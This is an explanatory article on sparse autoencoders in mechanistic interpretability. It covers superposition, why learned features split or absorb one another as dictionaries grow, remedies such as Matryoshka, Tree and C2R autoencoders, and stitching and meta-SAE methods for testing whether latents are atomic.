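# Decomposing neural network representations into interpretable features: when the decomposition stops

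## What is a feature, and how does a sparse autoencoder find one?

A language model is a neural network that processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use, each vector has 768 numbers. Later layers compute the model's prediction from these vectors, so any information about the text that affects the prediction must pass through them.

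Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. Much of this work involves splitting activation vectors into features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that researchers assume the network represents in its activations. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns a long list of candidate features from the activations alone. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the length of the list. Longer lists tend to contain more specific features, and researchers disagree about whether larger SAEs would eventually reach a set of indivisible features or keep finding finer ones for as long as people train them.

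### Why single neurons are the wrong units

The obvious candidates for the parts are the neurons, the single coordinates of the vector. Some neurons respond mainly to one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves and little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in the researchers' own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

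Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature, partly because the choice of coordinates can be arbitrary. Suppose two features lie along the two axes of a plane, so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features without losing any information, and rotating it back restores the original match. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to separate polysemantic neurons from a deeper problem that no rotation can fix, which is that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions.

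### Features as directions

If neurons are arbitrary, directions are the natural replacement. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of these directions:

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is the feature's value on the input, which is zero when the feature is absent.

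The formula doesn't specify what counts as a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the broadest definition, under which a feature is any function from texts to numbers. This suits the paper's mathematics, but Elhage and colleagues had already rejected it for interpretability because "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. Under the broad definition, the mixture is as much a feature as its ingredients, so a decomposition has no basic features to stop at. Elhage and colleagues also considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but this would exclude anything a network has discovered and people have not. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

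*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Nobody can refute the weak version, because finding a feature that isn't a direction is consistent with only some features being directions.

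Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim of linearity to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They cite a case that shows why the choice of feature matters. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers could read from the activations whether a square held a black or a white stone only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone" instead, because the network linearly encoded whose stone was on the square.

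### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these slightly overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can make a network represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

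Reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. This interference is tolerable only if few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a layer needs if at most k of m features are active on any input. With a sufficiently clever non-linear method of reading the features back, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. If each feature must be readable as a weighted sum of the neurons, the requirement grows roughly with the square of k. In both cases, the requirement grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer could in principle hold far more features than neurons.

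This evidence comes from mathematics about how many features can fit in a representation and from experiments on toy networks. It makes superposition in large language models plausible, but it doesn't show how many features any of those models has.

### The autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, the task is to find those directions from the activations alone. Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied this problem in 1996 as sparse coding, an account of how the visual cortex might represent images. Engineers know it as dictionary learning. Two papers in autumn 2023 made the breakthrough in language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues trained them on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation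 vectors.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero. The decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. The simplest choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

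Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the SAE. A latent consists of its activation fᵢ and its decoder direction dᵢ, the column of D that the latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by fᵢ, whenever it is active. The full list of decoder directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary size. Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

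loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it weighs.

The number of latents active on an input, usually averaged over many inputs, is called L0. One SAE trained on GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) has 49,152 latents and an L0 of 42.4, so more than 99.9 per cent of its latents are inactive on a typical token. The goal is features that people can interpret, but *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) explains that human judgements of interpretability are not differentiable, so training uses sparsity as a proxy.

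The encoder is deliberately simple. Better algorithms for sparse coding exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the model's own layers cannot access. An SAE encoder does about as much computation as one layer of the model. The argument is sensible, but Shi and colleagues note that whether it holds empirically is still an open question.

### An example by hand

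Take activation vectors with two numbers and a dictionary of three unit-length directions, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The encoder in this example uses the same three directions and no offsets, so the activation of latent i is the dot product of dᵢ and x, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose x = (2, 0). The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2·d₁ = (2, 0). The reconstruction is exact with only one active latent, even though three directions share two dimensions.

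Now suppose two features are present, the first with value 2 and the second with value 1. Then x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the first latent fires. The decoder returns (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75, and the second feature is lost because of interference. If all three features are present with equal values, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features present.

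The same vector also shows what the sparsity penalty is for. Because the three directions sum to zero, (1.5, 0.87) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and 3d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃. The reconstruction error is the same for both, but a penalty on the sum of the activations favors the first, whose activations sum to 3 instead of 6.

If the dictionary can grow, however, we can add a fourth direction that points along x. A single latent with activation 1.73 then reconstructs x, with a lower sum of activations and a lower L0 than either recipe. The loss doesn't penalize the extra dictionary entry, so a dedicated latent for "feature 1 together with feature 2" lowers the loss whether or not the network has such a feature.

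### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The SAEs in the literature differ mainly in how they keep f sparse. Leask and colleagues describe the four common designs.

- **ReLU with L1** penalises the sum of the activations (their L1 norm), and fixes the length of the decoder directions so that the SAE cannot dodge the penalty with small activations and long directions.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero.
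- **BatchTopK** keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so that k latents are active on average and a complicated input can have more of them than a simple one.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

The last three exist because the L1 penalty has the side effect of making activations too small. In the example above, let x = (2, 0) and λ = 0.1. If the first latent has activation a, the loss is (2 − a)² + 0.1a, which is smallest at a = 1.95 instead of the correct value, 2. The newer designs avoid this by constraining only whether a latent fires, not how large its activation is.

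### Latents are not features

A latent is something an SAE has learned, while a feature is something the network supposedly represents. The two are easy to confuse, and many papers use "feature" for both.

There is decent evidence that latents often come close. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent from examples, then use the description to predict where else the latent would fire. The predictions were more accurate for latents than for neurons, random directions or directions found by older statistical methods, although the advantage shrank in deeper layers and nearly vanished in the last. Bricken and colleagues examined individual latents closely, including one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which that latent is active.

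The same latent fails to fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different latent for Arabic script fires in exactly those places. We cannot tell from the latents whether the model has one feature for Arabic, which the two latents cover between them, or two features.

Questions of this sort need a way to compare latents, and two measures recur throughout the literature. Cosine similarity compares decoder directions. For directions d and e it is

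cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Any two of the three directions in the worked example have a cosine similarity of −0.5. Activation correlation compares behaviour instead. One runs both latents over the same large set of tokens and computes the Pearson correlation between their two series of activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step.

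Cosine similarity takes little compute to calculate, but it makes sense only for directions in the same activation space. Activation correlation also works for latents from two different models, if both models read the same text. Within one space, the two measures mostly agree when similarity is high. For two GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found that one measure accounts for 87 per cent of the variance in the other among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

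### Canonical units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's size were unlimited. They took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Leask and colleagues made the idea of such a set more precise by calling a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Their experiments led them to doubt that SAEs find a canonical set.

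All three matter to anyone who wants an inventory of what a model represents. If the inventory is not unique and two teams studying the same model get different lists, then "the model has a feature for legal language" may be a fact about one team's training run rather than about the model. Completeness matters most when a search finds nothing. A safety researcher who looks for a feature of deception and finds none has learned something about the model only if the list is complete.

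Atomicity is the hardest of the three to define. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. One dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and uses two per object. Another has nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", and uses one per object. Both cover every object, so they are equally complete, and the second is sparser. But to find where the network represents blue, a user of the second dictionary has to find three latents and notice what they share. Deleting "blue square" to stop the network representing blue would leave blue circles unaffected. Only the six-latent dictionary contains the parts that the network is assumed to use. We cannot assume what the parts of a real network are, so "indivisible" needs a test that can be run on activations.

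## Why do features split when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues saw latents split when they trained dictionaries of several sizes, from 512 latents to more than 131,000, on the same activations from a one-layer transformer. A small dictionary contained one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary of about 4,000 latents contained three. One fired on the letters in base64 strings and another on the digits, because of how the model's tokenizer divides such strings. The third fired on strings that encoded ordinary text in ASCII, a standard character code, but its firing seemed random until the researchers decoded the strings.

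Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic saw the same thing in 2024 in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model. A single latent for San Francisco in a dictionary of one million latents split into two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million.

The third base64 latent is decent evidence that a wider dictionary can reveal distinctions the model really makes, because nobody had labelled the ASCII strings for the SAE. But the training loss favours narrow latents whatever the model represents, which would also make latents narrower as the dictionary grows.

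### Splitting, absorption and composition

Papers often fail to distinguish three effects of the sparsity penalty. One is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks, which a larger dictionary replaces with latents for full stops, commas and question marks. The larger dictionary has no latent for punctuation in general, but the decoder direction of each narrow latent still contains the general punctuation direction, since every comma, for example, is a punctuation mark.

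In feature absorption, a general latent remains but stops firing on cases that a narrower latent covers. For example, a latent for female names can stop firing on "Lily" when a dedicated latent covers that name. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the effect. It is easy to miss because the examples on which the general latent fires are still all female names. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script looks like a case of absorption, since it misses some instances of "al-" that a second latent catches.

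Feature composition merges independent features, as in the dictionary of nine colour-shape combinations such as "blue square". Compared with six separate latents for the colours and shapes, it halves L0 but needs three more latents. The number of extra latents grows quickly with the number of values and properties. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, and a third property with ten values raises these to 30 and 1,000. A large dictionary has much more room for such combinations than a small one.

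Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a fault. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They saw little harm in this because both latents are easy to find and either level of detail might be useful. Bussmann and colleagues object that the model itself may use the general concept, which then has no latent. Absorption is harder to defend because a latent with hidden exceptions is misleading at any level of detail.

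### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

A child feature occurs only when its parent feature does, as "is the word *short*" occurs only with "starts with S". If the parent is present on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent, using one latent for each gives an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input.

If the child's latent instead adds both features to the reconstruction, and the parent's latent fires only when the child feature is absent, then the parent's latent is active on 20 per cent of inputs and the child's on 5 per cent. The average number of active latents per input falls to 0.25, and the reconstruction is still exact.

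Chanin and colleagues prove that there is a smooth downhill path from the first solution to the second. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular directions of length one for the parent and the child, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder reads the parent's latent along f₁ − δf₂ and the child's along f₂. Their decoder directions are f₁ and f₂ + δf₁. When both features are present, the input is f₁ + f₂, the two activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns

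(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

whatever the value of δ. The expected sum of the activations is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present (0.05) and p₁₀ the probability that the parent is present alone (0.20). This comes to 0.30 − 0.05δ, so every small step towards absorption lowers the L1 penalty.

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow to a length of 1.41, which SAEs with an L1 penalty normally forbid. The conclusion still holds if all decoder directions have length one. The absorbing latent then has to fire at 1.41 instead of 1, and the expected sum falls from 0.30 to 0.27 rather than to 0.25. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this version in *C2R* and show that TopK SAEs have the same problem, because an absorbing pair uses one of the k places, while a separate pair uses two.

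Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a simulation. They trained an SAE with four latents on activations made from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, with the frequencies used above. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the child occurred only with the parent, the SAE learned one latent for "parent without child" and another for "parent plus child". Spare capacity can't have been the cause, because the dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features. The effect was weaker but still present when the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, with the parent's latent firing at 0.67 instead of 1 whenever both were present.

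A wider dictionary makes absorption worse because it adds narrow latents that absorb broader features. Some splitting would occur even without a sparsity penalty. No single direction can represent a circular feature such as the day of the week, so an SAE needs several latents for it under any loss.

### One latent per input

Followed to its end, the preference for sparser codes leads to a dictionary with a latent for every input. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can do this exactly. For each training vector xᵢ, let latent i compute

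xᵢ · x − ½‖xᵢ‖²

On the input xᵢ, latent i has the value ½‖xᵢ‖². Any other latent j has the value ½‖xᵢ‖² − ½‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², which is smaller. Only latent i fires, and a decoder direction of the right length returns xᵢ. The dictionary gets a perfect score, because the reconstruction error on the training data is zero and L0 is 1. But it is useless, because it is a lookup table in which nothing connects one French sentence to another.

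A ReLU SAE can't always do this, since a latent tuned to one vector may also fire on a longer vector that points in nearly the same direction. Practical dictionaries are also far from the limit. Bussmann and colleagues' largest SAEs have 65,536 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens, or about 7,600 per latent. At that size, a latent used for a common combination is unavailable for some rarer feature, which then adds to the reconstruction error. This competition for latents is why ordinary SAEs find recognisable features at all. But it weakens with every latent researchers add, so the loss doesn't determine a size at which splitting should end.

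### The first-letter experiments

To measure absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept whose correct label they knew for every token, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, prompts containing lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded its activations at the last word, whose letter the model had to name. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the letter from the activation vector, on 80 per cent of the words and kept the other 20 per cent for testing. They then compared the probe with the best-matching latent for each letter in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

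No SAE matched the probe. In the sparsest SAEs, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words, and in the least sparse ones they caught most words but also fired on wrong ones. The cleanest letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. Yet it didn't fire on "short", even though the probe could detect the word's first letter and the model could name it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. This latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

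The researchers tested whether the model used that overlap, since it might have been incidental. Setting the "short" latent to zero damaged the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After they removed the S component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect, which showed that the information about the letter had moved into the "short" latent.

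To count cases of absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly, where no latent for the letter was active and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect when removed. The absorption rate is the number of these words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. It rose as SAEs became wider or sparser, but showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so adjusting the width or sparsity doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it.

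Later measurements suggest how much sparsity matters. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and training text from the same corpus, Bussmann and colleagues found an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 40, while Jin and colleagues found 0.19 with an L0 of 100. The comparison is rough because different teams trained the SAEs in separate runs.

The metric probably undercounts absorption. It ignores words on which several latents absorb the feature together, and words on which the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. It also fails after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token, and removing a latent at the original word changes little. On the other hand, spelling may be an unusually bad case, since every word in the vocabulary could have a latent that absorbs its first-letter feature. There is some evidence of problems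 outside spelling. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that two-valued attributes in a grammatical task split into many latents without a clear interpretation.

### Keeping the general latents

Training favors absorption because a general latent can stay inactive without making the reconstruction worse. The Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues penalize this by ordering the latents. In the main experiment, each of five nested groups had to reconstruct the activations on its own: the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

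Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is not. If the S latent fires on "short", the first group reconstructs the parent feature and misses only the child, for a squared error of 1 in the units of the earlier example. If the S latent does not fire, the first group misses both, and the error is 2. With the child present on 5 per cent of inputs, absorption adds 0.05 to the average error and reduces the sparsity penalty by at most 0.05λ, so it now lowers the total loss only if λ is greater than 1.

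Experiments support this. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the broad latent whole and also had separate latents for the two names.

On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. Its reconstructions explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 per cent for BatchTopK, and it took about 50 per cent longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, Matryoshka SAEs stayed about the same or improved on almost all the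 measures, while other designs often got worse.

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these failures come from a short-sighted training objective and are not fundamental limits of SAEs. Their evidence is strong for absorption but more indirect for composition. They measured how similar each decoder direction was to its most similar neighbour. This is a reasonable test because "blue square" and "blue circle" share a component, and have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if the underlying colours and shapes are perpendicular. The Matryoshka SAEs scored considerably lower. But "blue square" and "red circle" are both combinations and don't overlap at all, so low similarity doesn't prove that a dictionary contains no combinations. The ordering also doesn't make the general latents reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees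 the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

A Matryoshka SAE also doesn't specify which narrow latent belongs under which general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds this hierarchy into the network. The SAE has two or four levels, and a child latent can fire only if its assigned parent fires, so it can't absorb the parent by firing in its place. During training, an algorithm periodically moves children that never fire to parents that need more children.

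Firing together is a poor test of whether one latent is the parent of another. One latent in a Tree SAE fired on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but it also fired weakly on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was counted as its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the direction that a linear probe finds for the child's concept.

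On GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed the activations better. They also contained many more parent-child pairs that satisfied both conditions, but this is less impressive because Cao and colleagues designed the training to satisfy those conditions. The rigid tree also left many latents that never fired.

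### Penalising overlap across inputs

Jin and colleagues attribute splitting and absorption to the way ordinary sparsity penalties score each input separately. Their cross-sample consistency regularisation, or C²R, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar decoder direction. It takes the square root of the sum of squared activations for each of the two, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions, so a perpendicular pair adds nothing to the penalty.

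The parent and child from the earlier example show how this works. In a batch of 100 inputs, 20 contain only the parent and 5 contain both. Before the multiplication, separate latents score √25 + √5 = 7.24. An absorbing pair scores √20 + √10 = 7.63, because the combined latent has to fire at 1.41. Absorption therefore raises the batch penalty, although it lowered the sparsity penalty.

The reversal is only partial, because by the same formula a pair one third of the way to absorption scores 7.07, lower than either full separation or full absorption. Full separation scores lowest only when the penalty is multiplied by similarity, which reduces it to zero for perpendicular directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee is conditional, and report that the condition held for 88.1 per cent of the absorbing pairs they checked in trained SAEs.

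C²R was compared with other designs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 100, with results averaged over five training runs. One of these designs, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder directions without taking activations into account.

| Design | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Mean similarity to nearest decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
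| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 |

Jin and colleagues write that C²R has the lowest absorption rate in this comparison, but the Matryoshka SAE's rate is about half of C²R's. The differences in splitting are too small to mean much. With 26 letters, an average of 1.04 means that one letter needed a second latent, and 1.10 means that two or three did. C²R cut absorption to about a third of the BatchTopK rate without losing reconstruction quality, whereas the Matryoshka SAE lost a little.

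### Do the remedies give a stopping point?

Researchers choose the number and size of the groups in a Matryoshka SAE, and the number of levels in a Tree SAE, before training. They could always add another group or level of finer latents below the last. Bussmann and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it lets people train arbitrarily large SAEs and still find the general concepts. The tests don't measure indivisibility either, since a dictionary with an intact latent for "starts with S" would do well on the absorption test even if its finest latents were arbitrary fragments.

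C²R comes closer to a stopping rule, because it penalises overlapping fragments. Jin and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 10. Over that range, the mean similarity between neighbouring directions fell from 0.29 to 0.08 and the absorption rate from 0.19 to 0.04, with a decrease at every step. They did not find the plateau that might be expected if activations had a natural set of features and the penalty became strong enough to remove the fragments. They chose a weight of 5 because it was the strongest that didn't harm reconstruction. That is a sensible engineering choice, but it depends on how much error a researcher will tolerate.

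They also warn that the penalty may suppress features that are distinct but have moderately similar directions. A penalty on overlap can't distinguish two fragments of one feature from two related features when both pairs overlap by the same amount. Telling them apart requires some way to check whether a single latent has parts.

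## Can a learned feature be taken apart again?

Leask and colleagues developed two methods for comparing what SAEs of different sizes learn. In SAE stitching, researchers move latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves, to see if the smaller SAE was missing something. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE and used to look for parts within a single latent.

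### SAE stitching

Two SAEs trained on the same layer share one activation space, so researchers can add a latent from one to the other without converting it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compare each decoder direction in the larger SAE with every decoder direction in the smaller one, and keep the highest cosine similarity.
2. Class the latent as novel if this similarity is below a threshold, and as a reconstruction latent if it is above.
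3. Insert the novel latents into the smaller SAE and measure the change in the mean squared error.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to all the latents in the smaller SAE that it resembles closely enough to pass the threshold, and swap each linked group as a whole.

Reconstruction latents have to be swapped in rather than added, because adding one to the smaller SAE counts the same information twice. Suppose the input is 2d, where d is a unit vector, and the smaller SAE already outputs 2d. Adding a second latent that also contributes 2d makes the output 4d, which gives a squared error of 4.

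Leask and colleagues applied the method to eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes that double from 768 to 98,304, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the 2024 post by Bussmann and Leask that introduced the method, calls 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. Inserting a latent tends to raise the error instead of lowering it when its similarity is above roughly that value.

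They inserted each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE, one at a time, into the 768-latent SAE:

| Class of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Inserting all 657 novel latents together reduced the error by almost 10 per cent. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE, a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", has a cosine similarity of only 0.35. Both SAEs reconstruct text containing "make sure" worse than other text, but the gap is about twice as large for the smaller SAE (0.59 versus 0.29).

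When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of the latents were reconstruction latents, compared with 57 per cent here, so the novel latents aren't just an effect of training a second SAE. Swapping groups of reconstruction latents usually raised the error a little but almost always lowered L0, as we would expect if larger SAEs use these latents to describe the same information more sparsely.

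### Are the smaller dictionaries incomplete?

This is good evidence that the smallest SAEs miss features, but a latent classed as "novel" may only combine features the smaller SAE has. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions in equal parts, like "blue square", has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold. If it combines three, the similarity falls to 0.58, so stitching would class it as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three. Inserting such a latent would normally raise the error, because its parts would be counted twice, and only 29 of the 657 novel latents did so. But that result comes from the two smallest SAEs, which have the least room for combinations.

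Stitching also can't show that every dictionary is incomplete. The mean squared error fell with each doubling in dictionary size, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, but the first doubling reduced it by 18 per cent and the last by about 5 per cent. We can't tell from this whether the largest SAE has close to every feature. A further fall in the error wouldn't show that features were missing, because adding latents for common combinations of features could reduce the error even if the dictionary already had every feature.

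Bussmann and Leask tried to collect the novel latents without the redundant ones. Starting from the smallest SAE, they added latents from each larger one that had no close match among those already collected, then retrained the decoder. The resulting "Frankenstein" SAE had about 40,000 latents and reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, these stitched SAEs use many more latents per input. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Any SAE can reduce its error by using more latents per input, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many of the 98,304 latents were redundant.

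### Meta-SAEs

Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues suspected that these reconstruction latents were compositions, and trained a meta-SAE to decompose them.

The meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE rather than on text. It learned to rebuild each direction as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304, called meta-latents. There are too few meta-latents to store every decoder direction separately, so the meta-SAE had to learn components that many directions share. It explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions.

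The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and Patrick Leask, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post from the same project, give its decomposition:

Einstein ≈ 0.31 (science and scientists) + 0.30 (prominent figures) + 0.25 (astronomy) + 0.21 (German names and words) + 0.20 (electricity and energy) + 0.19 (words starting with a capital E)

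Most of this fits Einstein, although electricity wasn't his main subject. The researchers note that relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer concepts, so the nearest meta-latent is a more general one for physics terms. They decomposed a latent for rugby into sports, words starting with "R", Ireland, sports leagues and activities in general. They decomposed another, for the Android operating system, into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. They describe these examples as slightly cherry-picked. The most frequently used meta-latent, which is active for 2 per cent of the SAE's latents, has no clear meaning.

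To test the decompositions more systematically, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a description of each latent and each meta-latent. They then gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to identify that latent from a set of five. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

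This is an easy test, because the four wrong answers were random latents. "Scientists, prominent figures, German" is enough to pick the Einstein latent over one for "make sure", even if the decomposition omits most of what the Einstein latent represents. The descriptions also weren't independent of the answers, since GPT-4o-mini wrote each meta-latent's description from the latents that activate it, including the one it later had to identify. The result shows that meta-latents group related latents, but it is weaker evidence that those latents are built from them.

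### Does a sum of directions have parts?

The argument against atomic latents is that the Einstein latent's decoder direction is approximately a sum of a few other directions that people can interpret, so the latent must be a compound of simpler features.

The approximation is loose, with 45 per cent of the variance left over across the whole dictionary. For Einstein, the squares of the six coefficients add up to 0.37, so the named parts would account for about 37 per cent of the direction's squared length if the six directions had length one and were perpendicular to each other. The true figure depends on how much the six overlap, but there is clearly room for something specific to Einstein. The 2024 post acknowledges this and says the remainder might be unique to him or might have parts of its own.

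Still, 55 per cent is far more than chance. If the decoder directions and meta-latents were all random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the best four out of 2,304 meta-latents would explain only about 5 per cent of the variance. So the decoder directions share structure, but the latents need not be compounds of other interpretable features. For example, each latent's direction in a family could be the sum of a component shared by the whole family and a component unique to that latent, with all the components equal in length and perpendicular to each other. A single meta-latent for the shared component would then explain half the variance of every member, even though no latent was a sum of other interpretable features. This might be a useful way for a network to represent related features, because features that predict similar next words could share some of their effect on later layers.

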